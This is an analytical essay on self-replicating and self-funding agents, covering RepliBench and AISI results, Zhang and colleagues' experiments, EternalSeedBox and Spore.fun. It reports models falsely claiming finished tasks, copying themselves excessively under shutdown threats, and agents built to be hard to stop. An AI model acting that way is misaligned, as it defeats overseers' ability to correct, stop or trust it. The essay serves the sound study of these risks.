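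These are pass@10 scores. Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model reaches 50 per cent on this measure when *p* is only about 6.7 per cent, so it could pass while failing about 14 of every 15 attempts.

That is a reasonable standard for a safety test, since a dangerous agent might need to succeed only once. It is too generous for an agent that pays its own way, because failed attempts cost money. These are the "retries" in the break-even condition. At a success rate of 6.7 per cent, an agent needs about 15 attempts per success on average. If each attempt used a dollar's worth of inference, one success would cost as much as a day's running in the earlier example. Some failures also prevent another attempt, such as when a company bans the account.

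The models did best where the task had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a server of the right size and handle payments in digital money. They had trouble getting past realistic defences around model weights and building a deployment that would keep running. All of them failed the "know your customer" test, which imitates a bank's identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better.

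There is little evidence on whether models can make money. AISI reports that they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. An agent that lives on gifts could still count as maintaining itself if its own efforts bring them in, as a nestling's begging brings in food. But a server has to be paid for every month, and one donation from a simulated person doesn't show that a model could bring in a regular income.

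Some of the low scores may understate what the models could do. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed unethical.

### Results since then

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 families over time. Success rates rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two models by summer 2025. The report does not give these as pass@10 scores, so they are not directly comparable with the April results. The leading models were still better at obtaining money and computing than at setting up copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

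The report covers models released up to October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process of spreading across machines in simplified tests, while many smaller models could complete only parts of it.

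### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

RepliBench tests each capability separately. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do the tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed in replicating. The results are therefore most useful for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the skills to do the harm in question, which safety researchers call an inability argument.

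One reason for the caution is that a model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would have only about a 13 per cent chance of passing all four in one attempt. Retrying would improve those odds, but mistakes at one stage could make the next harder. Testers prepare the starting position for each separate task, whereas in a real sequence the agent would start each stage with whatever it left behind at the previous one. As AISI points out, it would also have to avoid detection throughout. It would then have to keep paying its bills after the point at which a test would end.

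A model that fails two of the hardest parts of RepliBench, passing a bank's identity check and getting hold of its own weights, could still keep an agent going. It could use a wallet instead of a bank account, and the agent could buy inference from the company that hosts the weights.

Other researchers have tested more of the sequence at once. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 AI systems replicated themselves from end to end. *SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) grades models separately on starting a copy (replication) and keeping it going (persistence). Neither test required the models to earn the money for their machines, so even top marks on both wouldn't show that a model can fund itself.

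### Replication in developers' safety policies

AI companies have treated replication as a warning sign since at least 2023. That September, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. Under the first version, a model reached level 3 if it had certain abilities leading towards autonomous replication, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical forum post about the version that replaced it.

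Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced new capability thresholds that October. A forum post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, quotes the new wording on autonomy. Anthropic now regarded a certain level of autonomy as an "important checkpoint" on the way to automated AI research and other worrying capabilities, such as autonomous replication. It aimed to meet the level 3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The post criticizes this as an unexplained downgrade. The new policy does look weaker, since aiming to be close to a standard is a smaller commitment than requiring it.

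Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organized differently. Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix contains the notes on safety levels.

Other developers took up similar tests. Zhang and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the system cards, or safety documents, that OpenAI published with o1 and o3-mini.

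The post that quotes Anthropic's wording also mentions models "generating their own revenue and using it to run copies of themselves" in operations that are hard to shut down. Such a model would very nearly be a self-funding agent with descendants. But the safety concern does not depend on who pays, since an agent that spread to thousands of machines would be just as hard to stop if a criminal paid all its bills.

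### Copying without instructions

In RepliBench, models try to replicate because they are instructed to. High scores show that they have the ability, but an animal also maintains itself without being asked, as a rabbit does when it forages. AISI's trends report defines self-replication as copying without explicit prompting, yet the success rates it gives come from assigned tasks. AISI says there is not yet any evidence of models attempting to copy themselves unprompted.

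Zhang and colleagues tested what agents do when copying would help but nobody has mentioned it. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work, and ran ten trials per model in each of two situations. The agents could start more instances of their own service. The researchers recorded whether the agents did so and how often they started more than the task required, which the researchers call the overuse rate.

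In one situation, requests were arriving too fast, and the agent had to bring its load back down to a healthy level. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both started new instances in all ten trials, so a test that recorded only whether they did so would have rated them the same. But Qwen created more instances than it needed every time, with 66 in total, while Claude never did, with 20.

In the other situation, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service to save resources. The models' ranking reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 starting too many instances in nine out of ten trials and Qwen in none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to survival can lead otherwise restrained models to copy themselves aggressively.

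The agent may simply have been following its instructions, under which its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available and it had to take appropriate measures if the number of instances fell. A conscientious human administrator with no stake in the service might also have started some spare instances. Because keeping the service running was the assigned task, the behaviour cannot show whether the agent was concerned with its own survival.

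A variation on the overload task separates the two a little better. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to use any cluster resources, the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself fell from 90 to 20 per cent. When they added a warning that an agent which failed the task would be shut down and replaced, the share rose to 30 per cent, which is one more trial out of the ten in each condition. The number of trials with too many instances rose from none to two, which is still weak evidence. Under the ban, with or without the warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies and Claude Sonnet 4 made them in every trial, so the threat had no visible effect on whether either model replicated.

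The warning also gave the agents another reason to finish the job they had already been assigned. A test in which shutting down was the best way to complete the task would be more informative. The agents also didn't have to consider the cost of copying themselves, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the cluster.

### What gets copied

Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying the weights, code and software environment to other machines. But in their experiments, models such as Claude and o4-mini ran on outside computers, and the agents reached them over the internet. A "replica" of Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore another instance of the agent's service, with no copy of the weights, that sent its requests to the same hosted model.

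*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that agents that copy themselves without their model's weights will become common before agents that copy the weights too. It focuses on agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular early in 2026. Anyone can download the scaffold, so OpenClaw agents differ only in their stored memories and a few text files describing their character and instructions. The identity files total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much, and some developers guard them. RepliBench also allows for such agents, in a version of its threat model that leaves out the weights.

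An agent that saves resources by copying only its files depends more on others. It needs a company to keep selling it inference, and that company can refuse. Hosting firms and payment services can also cut it off, so its lineage lasts only if new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. According to the post, an agent might switch to another provider's model if its current provider blocks it.

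An agent built on open weights, which anyone may download, can take the model with it and run it without a provider's permission, but it needs much better hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models in their experiments on machines with four high-end graphics processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. For the hosted models, 32 gigabytes and no graphics processor were enough. An agent that carries its own weights therefore needs a much more expensive server and has to find enough work to keep it busy.

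This complicates the question of what the agent maintains. An agent that uses a hosted model pays to keep its process and files, not the weights. If it switches models whenever a cheaper one comes along, the weights cannot be what continues, just as a firm remains the same firm when it changes accountants. The files are the best candidate for what continues.

An agent with open weights would not usually be maintaining its model as well, because many other computers already hold the same weights, which would survive the loss of the agent's copy. The agent secures only its own access to the weights. But if it had trained them further and held the only copy of the result, its income would keep that new model from being lost.

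A persona, a stable character that a model can adopt, may outlast both the files and the weights. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, researchers took a persona from online communities and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further to express it reliably. The model, in character, then directed the transfer of the persona to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers report that the transfer worked without the original instructions and that the first persona had trouble telling the offspring from itself. That test is not very strict, because a model may be a poor judge of the difference. Still, the persona moved between unrelated sets of weights, so it is another candidate for what persists. A comment on *Personality Self-Replicators* makes the more general claim that every natural kind of "self" corresponds to an agent that could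 try to replicate.

Easy copying also makes failure easier to reverse. An agent whose 50 kilobytes of files are on a dozen disks loses very little when one server shuts down, and anyone who finds the files can restart it even if every instance runs out of money. Getting better at copying itself therefore makes an agent less precarious, unless its lineage has to keep paying for every disk that holds a copy.

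Copying might, however, produce a survival goal that no developer assigned. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how this could happen. Agents alter their own files as they work, so copies come to differ. Versions that spread more, for whatever reason, become more common, so over time the population would contain more agents that are good at persisting and inclined to do so. The post presents this as a forecast. If it came true, agents would try to stay solvent partly because earlier agents that didn't try had left fewer copies, and not only because a developer told them to. This selection doesn't require the copies to understand what they are doing. Replication doesn't even require an AI model, as the servers of a project called EternalSeedBox show.

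## EternalSeedBox: servers that pay for their own successors

EternalSeedBox is a program that rents a server, shares videos from it and, once it has enough money, rents another server and installs a copy of itself there. It contains no language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a design in which a few fixed rules about money determine every decision. If paying for its own upkeep were enough to make a system self-maintaining, this simple program would be self-maintaining as soon as it had an income.

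People proposed self-funding programs long before language models existed. In a message to a cryptography mailing list titled *autonomous agents*, Back (1998) suggested a market in computing power, bandwidth and disk space where programs could run for as long as they paid. *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) outlined a file-hosting service that would charge users in Bitcoin and delete any file whose balance stayed negative for too long. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* cites StorJ as an early illustration of a program that sells services, rents servers with the proceeds and, if it is profitable enough, starts more copies of itself.

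### The twelve-hour rule

Each copy of EternalSeedBox, called a node, runs on a virtual private server, a rented share of a machine in a data centre. The node rents the server from SporeStack, a company that takes Bitcoin and lets software place orders. A seedbox is a server that shares files over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. The nodes select the files they share from about three million YouTube videos whose licences allow anyone to redistribute them.

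A person sets up and funds the first node. From then on, each node checks its finances every twelve hours. The main quantity is its runway, the number of days for which it can pay. The node goes through four options in order and takes the first that applies:

1. **Failsafe:** if less than two days remain on its server, it sends all its Bitcoin to the richest node it can find. It makes no more decisions and keeps sharing files until the lease ends.
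2. **Top-up:** if less than 30 days remain, it buys enough credit to get back to 30. It then goes on to consider copying itself.
3. **Spawn:** if it would still have a large enough reserve afterwards, it rents a server for a child, installs the program there and sends the child some money.
4. **Do nothing:** it waits for the next check.

Because the failsafe comes before the top-up, a node in its last two days gives its money away even if a late payment would have covered another month's rent. Any Bitcoin still in its wallet when the server expired would be lost for good, so the rule protects the fleet's money, even though the node can then no longer pay its rent.

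The reserve for copying depends on an inherited number called caution, which can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.9:

reserve = 60 days × (1 + caution)

The first node has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days of running costs. A server costs €98 per 30 days, which makes the reserve about €294. The reserve ranges from 81 days of running costs at the lowest caution to 114 days at the highest.

Suppose a node with a caution of 0.5 has a total runway of 160 days, worth about €523. It has already paid for 30 of those days on its own server. It spends €98 on the child's first 30 days, which leaves it with Bitcoin worth another 100 days, and sends the child 40 per cent of that, about €131. The child starts with 70 days, and the parent has exactly the 90 days it needs. With a runway of 159 days, the parent would have had to wait.

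A child node inherits its parent's caution value, with a small random change and a slight pull towards 0.5. Caution is the only trait that varies by inheritance, and a node's value never changes.

The rule does not depend on where the money came from or whether more is likely to arrive, so a node with savings and no customers copies itself as readily as one with steady business.

### €10,000 and no customers

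Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the fleet in a simulation on one workstation. They replaced the Bitcoin network with a private copy and SporeStack with an imitation that answered the same requests. Each "server" was a container, an isolated environment on the workstation with its own files and network address. The nodes ran their ordinary code with shorter waiting times, so a simulated day took about 22 seconds.

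In one run, the first node received €10,000 and the fleet never earned anything. All 33 births happened in the first 25 days. The first death came on day 49, and the fleet was extinct at day 153.

The rules largely explain how long each node lived. A parent keeps copying itself until another child would take it below its reserve, so many nodes ended up with about 90 days to live, which was also the median lifespan. A parent's later children inherited less and lived for about 60 days, or 30 if they inherited almost nothing. One node reached 151 days because dying nodes had sent it their leftover money.

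At €3.27 a day, a single server that never copied itself could have run on €10,000 for 3,061 days, or more than eight years. The fleet spent the same money in five months because its copies added rent without earning anything, not because anything malfunctioned.

### Simulated income

In the other run, the first node started with about €1,000 in Bitcoin and 90 days of prepaid rent, and an outside source paid the fleet every day. The run lasted 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. After its initial growth, the fleet mostly had between 40 and 80 nodes, and it was still operating when the workstation crashed.

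Each day's payment was 8 to 10 times the fleet's rent. The private Bitcoin network lost about half the transfers under the load, but the nodes still received four or five times what they needed on average. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that this is well above any realistic income and that the run tests the replication mechanism, not whether the business would be profitable.

The total payment also rose with the number of nodes, so each new node came with its own income. The simulation therefore left out the competition for customers that real copies would face.

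Many nodes died despite the generous average because the source divided the money unevenly. It also stopped paying when the fleet reached 60 nodes, because the workstation could not run many more, and started again when the number fell to 40. The median lifespan was 60 days, but some nodes lasted most of the run. A node that received a lot of money early could have several children and still keep a large surplus, and the children of these few rich nodes replaced the many nodes that ran out of money.

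### Selection for low caution

Dogariu and Pouwelse expected the pauses in income to reveal a trade-off. Low-caution nodes would have more children while money was coming in, and high-caution nodes would survive better when it stopped. They left out the first 200 days, when caution had not yet varied much, and split the nodes at the median:

| | Low caution | High caution |
|---|---|---|
| Births per node per day, with income | 0.0294 | 0.0198 |
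| Deaths per node per day, without income | 0.0066 | 0.0088 |

The low-caution nodes did have about 50 per cent more children. But the more cautious nodes, which were expected to survive better, died slightly more often. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. They suspect that the pauses were too short for a larger reserve to matter.

The reserves also differed little. The highest caution among the live nodes counted was 0.677, which requires a reserve of about 101 days, only 20 days more than the minimum.

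At day 450, low-caution nodes were about twice as common as mutation alone would make them, which fits the difference in birth rates. Nodes with a caution below 0.432 made up 40 per cent of the fleet, those above 0.504 made up 43 per cent, and those in between 16 per cent. The high group's size does not contradict their conclusion, because mutation pulls every lineage towards 0.5, almost exactly where that group starts. If caution had no effect on births or deaths, mutation alone would eventually put nearly half the nodes in the high group, about a third in the middle and about a fifth in the low group.

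This is only one run, and many of the nodes were close relatives, so a single ancestor that happened to be both rich and incautious could have produced much of the pattern. If the result is right, it is a simple, simulated case of the selection that *Personality Self-Replicators* forecasts for language-model agents.

### What a live fleet would need

A live node would need to earn €3.27 a day, and Dogariu and Pouwelse have not designed a way for it to earn this. BitTorrent rewards users for uploading while they are downloading, but once they have the file, they have no reason to pay the server that supplied it. The fleet's storage costs €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the €20 to €25 that commercial providers charge.

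Dogariu and Pouwelse think people might pay this premium for material that other services refuse to host. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the present catalogue of YouTube videos, which most people can watch on YouTube. TorrentFreak's *Researchers Create Self-Replicating Seedbox in Quest for Decentralized Democracy*, which calls the seedbox Mycelium, describes community members funding new servers with Bitcoin. A fleet funded this way would depend on its supporters' continued interest.

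People also control the program. Every minute, a live node checks an online code repository and installs any new version it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Whoever controls the repository could shut down the whole fleet or take its money. Dogariu and Pouwelse switched this feature off in the simulation and plan to let users vote on changes instead.

People also repair the fleet through the repository. During development, when someone fixed a bug in the code, every node picked up the fix. The nodes renew their leases, but they can't fix their own software. They also have only one supplier, so if SporeStack closed or changed its ordering system, they could not renew their leases until someone rewrote the code.

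### Earlier servers from the same group

For a decade before EternalSeedBox, students whom Pouwelse supervised at Delft University of Technology had been building self-replicating economic agents that acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market. Dogariu and Pouwelse still call EternalSeedBox the first such agent.

*Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, 2016) presents TENNET, a program meant to run exit nodes for Tribler, the university's anonymous file-sharing software. An exit node fetches files from the public internet for users who want to stay hidden, so complaints about the download go to the node's host. TENNET would earn credits for its uploads, sell them for Bitcoin and use the money to rent servers for itself and its children.

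The students' first prototype automatically bought a server and installed the program on it. While testing it, they rented several real servers and found problems that a faithful copy of a marketplace would not reveal. One host shut down an exit node for copyright infringement in less than a day, while another let an exit node use six times its bandwidth allowance. TENNET ordered servers through the hosts' web forms, and some hosts blocked it as a bot. One host changed its website just before a larger trial, and the students then had no time to run the trial.

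They never tested the full cycle of earning and copying because the market for the credits wasn't ready. They admitted that nobody yet wanted to buy the credits, and planned a bot that would buy them with Bitcoin. TENNET's income would then have come from its own backers, much like the $10,000 that one operator circulated among 337 wallets.

The next version was PlebNet. *PlebNet* (Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer, 2017) describes it as an autonomous program that sells what it earns as an exit node for Bitcoin, then uses the Bitcoin to buy servers. The group later renamed it Dollynator. Tribler's *Dollynator* explains that each child inherits a table of scores for hosting offers, based on which ones its ancestors managed to buy and how much they earned there. EternalSeedBox nodes inherit only a tolerance for risk. Dollynator also came with an optional bot to prop up demand for its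 credits.

Given PlebNet's design, EternalSeedBox was probably not the first of its kind. Dogariu and Pouwelse also report only simulated server replications, whereas TENNET's developers rented real machines. EternalSeedBox adds a record of whole lineages over hundreds of simulated days.

### The self-employed contract

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program that needs no server of its own. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, where it can hold money and run when someone calls it. Each contract in the paper has a "genome", a set of numbers from which it draws a tree-like picture. It sells tokens that represent ownership of the picture, and when it holds enough money it creates a copy of itself with a slightly altered genome. The researchers call it self-employed because it earns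 money by selling its own work.

A contract on Ethereum cannot start a transaction, so Masumori and colleagues have theirs pay whoever calls it slightly more than the call costs. The caller chooses when the contract runs, but the contract's code determines what it does, including whether it copies itself.

By 2022 the population had reached 225 on an Ethereum test network, where the money has no real value. Masumori and colleagues took this as confirmation that the system worked, but they don't report what evolved or how much real buyers would pay. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, points out that people's purchases decide which contracts reproduce. Selection would therefore favour pictures that people like, whereas in EternalSeedBox it acted on how nodes managed their money. (In a later project, Spore.fun, agents raise money by selling tokens of another kind.)

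Masumori and colleagues want to create agents that live for themselves and not as tools for people. But a smart contract pays no rent to stay on the blockchain. If it runs out of money, it stops acting but remains there for as long as the network runs, and a single sale could restart it years later. It needs money to act and reproduce but not to exist, so it is much less precarious than a node with an expiring lease.

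A designer can add a running cost artificially. Suzuki built an agent that pays a "metabolic" charge in every cycle and cannot continue without a positive balance. It runs on a test version of another blockchain, Solana. The agent depends on money only because the protocol imposes this charge, and the design gives it no way to earn any.

### What the nodes maintain

EternalSeedBox would earn its own running costs only if customers paid for its files. In the simulation, the nodes paid all their bills, but with money they had not earned. They received random shares of income just for running, regardless of how many files they uploaded. The fleet spent roughly €89,000 on servers, of which only about €1,300 could have come from its starting funds.

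The rules protect the lineage more than any single node, as the failsafe shows. A node has no model weights to preserve, and the program stays in a public repository whether or not the fleet survives. The fleet's income would preserve its running servers, their balances and their evolved caution values. If other people started nodes from the same code, it could be hard to tell which ones belonged to the lineage. *Proof-of-Descendancy* (Ahmed, 2026), another thesis that Pouwelse supervised, addresses this problem for language-model agents by having each parent sign a certificate for its child.

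A node whose lease ran out could not be recovered, because its server and any money left in its wallet would be gone. If the whole fleet failed, anyone with about €1,000 could download the program and start a new one, but the new fleet would begin with a caution of 0.5 and without whatever the old one had evolved.

A node's rules direct nearly all its decisions toward survival. If SporeStack raised its prices, each node's runway would shrink and it would wait longer before copying itself. The nodes would keep renewing their leases even if shutting down became the best way to distribute the videos, because no rule makes renewal depend on whether the videos reach anyone. Dogariu and Pouwelse wrote this priority into the code, and the nodes cannot question or revise it, although their behaviour alone would suggest that survival was an end in itself for them.

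A node meets a minimal version of Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, because it tops up its lease several weeks before it expires. But it can only draw on its savings, whereas a bacterium can swim towards more sugar. It has no model of itself or of what brings in its income. The closest it comes to foresight is subtracting the cost of a child from its runway. It cannot look for customers or change its prices. Nor can it compare the consequences of different plans, which Kirchhoff and colleagues require for adaptive active inference. If its customers left, it would keep making the same checks every twelve hours until its money ran out.

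## Spore.fun: agents funded by selling tokens

Spore.fun, which began in December 2024, put language-model agents on the open internet and had them raise real money from strangers, whereas EternalSeedBox's income was only simulated. Each agent issues a memecoin, a crypto token whose price depends almost entirely on how many people want to own it.

Marvin Tong, the founder of the computing company Phala, created the experiment with Phala's team. In his launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), Tong summed up the rules as "make money, survive, reproduce; otherwise, fail and perish" and warned readers not to invest lightly.

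### The life cycle

The most detailed account comes from Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*. A new agent's life has four stages:

1. It creates a token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain, and opens an account on the social network X.
2. It posts on X to attract buyers, and pays for its computing from its treasury.
3. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent copies its own settings, changes some of them at random and starts one or more children, each with its own wallet and token.
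4. If the token misses that mark within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) gives slightly different rules. In this version, a successful agent has two children, and an agent dies when its valuation falls below a certain level and its money goes to its parent. Holders of the parent's token vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

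The inherited settings include how often the agent posts, how its prompts are written and when it moves money, whereas an EternalSeedBox node inherits only a single caution value. But all the Spore.fun agents use the same language model, so its weights don't vary between agents or evolve.

The $500,000 is the latest token price multiplied by the total number of tokens, not money the agent has. The founding agent's token, SPORE, has a supply of one billion, so it reaches $500,000 at a price of a twentieth of a cent, no matter how few tokens trade at that price. In May 2025 SPORE had a valuation of $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

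### What a trusted execution environment proves

Spore's agents run in trusted execution environments, which Xu proposed for protecting an agent's keys. In these environments, the processor isolates part of its memory so that neither the operating system nor the server's administrator can read or change what is inside. An agent running there can generate a private key that nobody else ever sees.

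The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, through remote attestation. Anyone can take the program's published code and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. The processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the published program is running on genuine hardware.

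This assurance matters most to people who buy the tokens. A developer who held an agent's keys could empty its wallet and disappear, which crypto traders call a rug pull. Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) promotes sealed environments as the way to build "unruggable" agents.

Attestation does not show that the agent is independent of its operator. A valid attestation confirms only that the published code is running, and that code may let the developer shut the agent down. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people who had worked with such agents. One developer explained that a single key, several keyholders or a vote can control updates. With a single key, one person could replace the program. Another interviewee pointed out that the models run outside the blockchain and that the agents interact with the public on centralised platforms.

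A host who cannot read an agent's memory can still cut power to the machine. Attestation also does not show who supplies the money.

### Fourteen agents in five generations

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected more than 17,000 of the founding agent's posts, traced the tokens on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. About 94 per cent of the posts were replies to other accounts.

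The founder had two children, called Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, making 13 offspring. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were dead and only the founder was still running. The founder was the only agent without mutations, so there is no sign in this run that inheritance made later agents better at surviving.

One cause of the deaths was automated traders known as snipers. They could watch the wallets that paid for new launches on the public blockchain and buy up a child's first tokens the moment they appeared. Ordinary buyers then had little reason to buy. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had touched least, but this annoyed genuine buyers. A second patch had the agent start launches at random, abandon any with suspicious early trading and announce the address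 only when the buying looked natural.

Hu and Rong describe this as an arms race between predators and prey. But it was the developers who defended the prey, by noticing the problem and rewriting the program. Hu and Rong concede that the developers' help was crucial to later generations, and ask whether agents that need such protection are really living in the wild.

Outsiders could also influence the agents through the agents' memories. People on X found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would store it and begin to repeat it.

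Adam and Eve had identical code, but they responded differently when a developer suggested adding "community DNA", meaning traits proposed by people, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve posted in support of the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to two weeks of separate experience, but caution that the posts are model output and don't show intent. The difference may not come from experience, because a language model can answer the same question differently even with the same memories, and there was only one pair to compare.

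The two posts affected later generations only because a person, Tong, then turned the disagreement into rules. Adam's descendants would launch tokens with no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept people's proposals and reserve fixed shares of their money for running costs and other purposes.

### After the boom

CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* and the price tracker Mobula make it possible to follow SPORE beyond the end of the study:

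| Date | Valuation of SPORE | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | About $81 million | Highest price, a week after the launch |
| 18 May 2025 | $1.1 million | Only the founder still running |
| 26 June 2025 | About $489,000 | Below the threshold for having children |
| Late November 2026 | About $62,000 | About seven cents' worth of trading in a day |

Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* reports that the founder has not posted on X since January 2026. Its program may still be running, and it may still have savings. But it can hardly be earning enough to keep running, because seven cents a day would not pay for a server even if the agent received all of it.

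Lack of money may not explain the silence. At the $15 a day assumed in earlier examples, the $114,000 in its wallet in May 2025 would have lasted more than 20 years. But sealed computing may cost much more, and if the wallet held mostly memecoins, its value would have collapsed with the market.

### Living on speculation

Phala calls Spore.fun a "closed-loop economy" because token sales pay for computing, but the money comes from traders outside the loop. In return, they get a token that may rise in price and a say in what the next agents will be like, but no summary, file or picture that they wanted for its own sake. Their role is similar to that of dog breeders, who feed their dogs and decide which puppies to raise.

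An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, had already shown how much money attention could bring. The chatbot, which the artist Andy Ayrey set up on X, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its fans then launched a memecoin, GOAT, that reached a $1 billion valuation. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that experienced crypto users treat money put into such an agent as a game token and don't really care if they lose it.

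An agent that depends on attention for its income could still count as self-maintaining, since buskers depend on it too. If the founding agent's thousands of replies kept people buying its token, they helped pay for the computing it ran on.

The timing makes that doubtful. A developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that buyers put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed, before either agent could have done much to attract them. SPORE reached its highest price within a week of launch and then lost nearly 99 per cent of its value by mid-May, although the founder posted prolifically for most of that time. The posts may have slowed the fall, and memecoins were slumping generally. Still, the price seems to have depended far more on public demand for such tokens than on anything the agent did.

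Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected the agents' survival more than any trait in their original design. That is a problem for selection as well as for self-maintenance. If luck and fashion determine which agents reproduce, useful settings have little chance to spread.

### Why an open environment might matter

Hu and Rong have a reason to welcome this dependence on outsiders. They work in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemicals. One of the field's unsolved problems is open-ended evolution, which never stops producing new forms.

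Two well-known attempts, Tierra and Avida, are populations of small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional mutations. In Tierra, some programs evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce, and others evolved defences. After a burst of such adaptations, evolution in both systems levelled off. The instructions available to the programs were fixed and their surroundings hardly changed, so they ran out of new adaptations.

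Hu and Rong argue that these worlds were too closed. Life on Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, which it uses to build and maintain complex structures, and it faces new problems as its environment changes. On Spore.fun, money from traders takes the place of sunlight, and the unpredictable behaviour of people and markets creates new problems.

The comparison with sunlight is weaker than the point about novelty. Tierra's programs never lacked energy, because the computer gave them processing time for as long as it was switched on. In Spore.fun, the supply was no longer fixed by design, and an agent could win or lose it. That brings the agents closer to organisms, which have to find their food. But in Moreno and Mossio's theory, an autonomous organism also governs its exchanges with its environment, and Spore's agents had little control over when the money came or stopped.

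Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, also class Spore.fun as artificial life "in the wild" and expect such systems to have potentially far richer dynamics than closed simulations. They emphasise that selection comes from the outside world rather than a predefined benchmark. This is only partly true of Spore.fun, where the market determined each token's price but the developers set the $500,000 requirement for having children.

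The results so far do not support the hope of open-ended evolution. Hu and Rong raise it as a possibility for discussion, and a run with 13 offspring was too small to establish it. An open environment can supply new resources and problems, but it can also wipe out a small population before it has time to evolve.

### Independence that comes from the infrastructure

A year later, in *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) turned from evolution to who can stop such an agent. They define sovereignty narrowly: a system is sovereign if, in practice, no single party can shut it down. An agent's sovereignty comes from where it runs rather than how clever it is, which they call infrastructural sovereignty.

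They describe six layers that an agent depends on: cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, a blockchain, a marketplace for independently owned computers, the sealed environment, and the agent's own software. Each layer has some degree of "hardness", or resistance to interference and collapse. Every layer protects the agent, but a failure in any of them can bring it down.

This separates sovereignty from ability. A highly capable agent on an ordinary cloud service has little sovereignty because the company can switch it off, while a program that follows a few rigid rules can have a great deal if it runs on a blockchain that no single party controls. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) similarly calls an agent's autonomy "a property of the substrate", and adds that people put agents on blockchains to earn money.

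Hu and Rong rate Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign and write that even its developers cannot terminate an agent once it is running, but in an earlier paper they reported that the developers had a "kill switch" and could end any agent at will. The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers and describes them changing the program during the run. In that paper, Hu and Rong also noted that X could restrict or suspend the accounts through which the agents reached their buyers.

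Even complete sovereignty of this kind would not make an agent self-maintaining. The companies and volunteers who run the computers keep a hard infrastructure going, and the agent relies on it much as a glider in the Game of Life relies on a fixed grid that it does nothing to preserve. The harder the infrastructure, the less an agent has to do to stay in existence, except that it still needs money. Hu and Rong acknowledge that these agents depend on token markets for funding, so an agent that nobody could switch off might still be unable to pay for the computers it runs on.

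### What survived and what could be lost

Spore's agents raised money from outsiders and spent it on their own computing, so their income, unlike EternalSeedBox's, was real. But it is doubtful how much of that money their own activity brought in, and the developers still did essential repairs for free.

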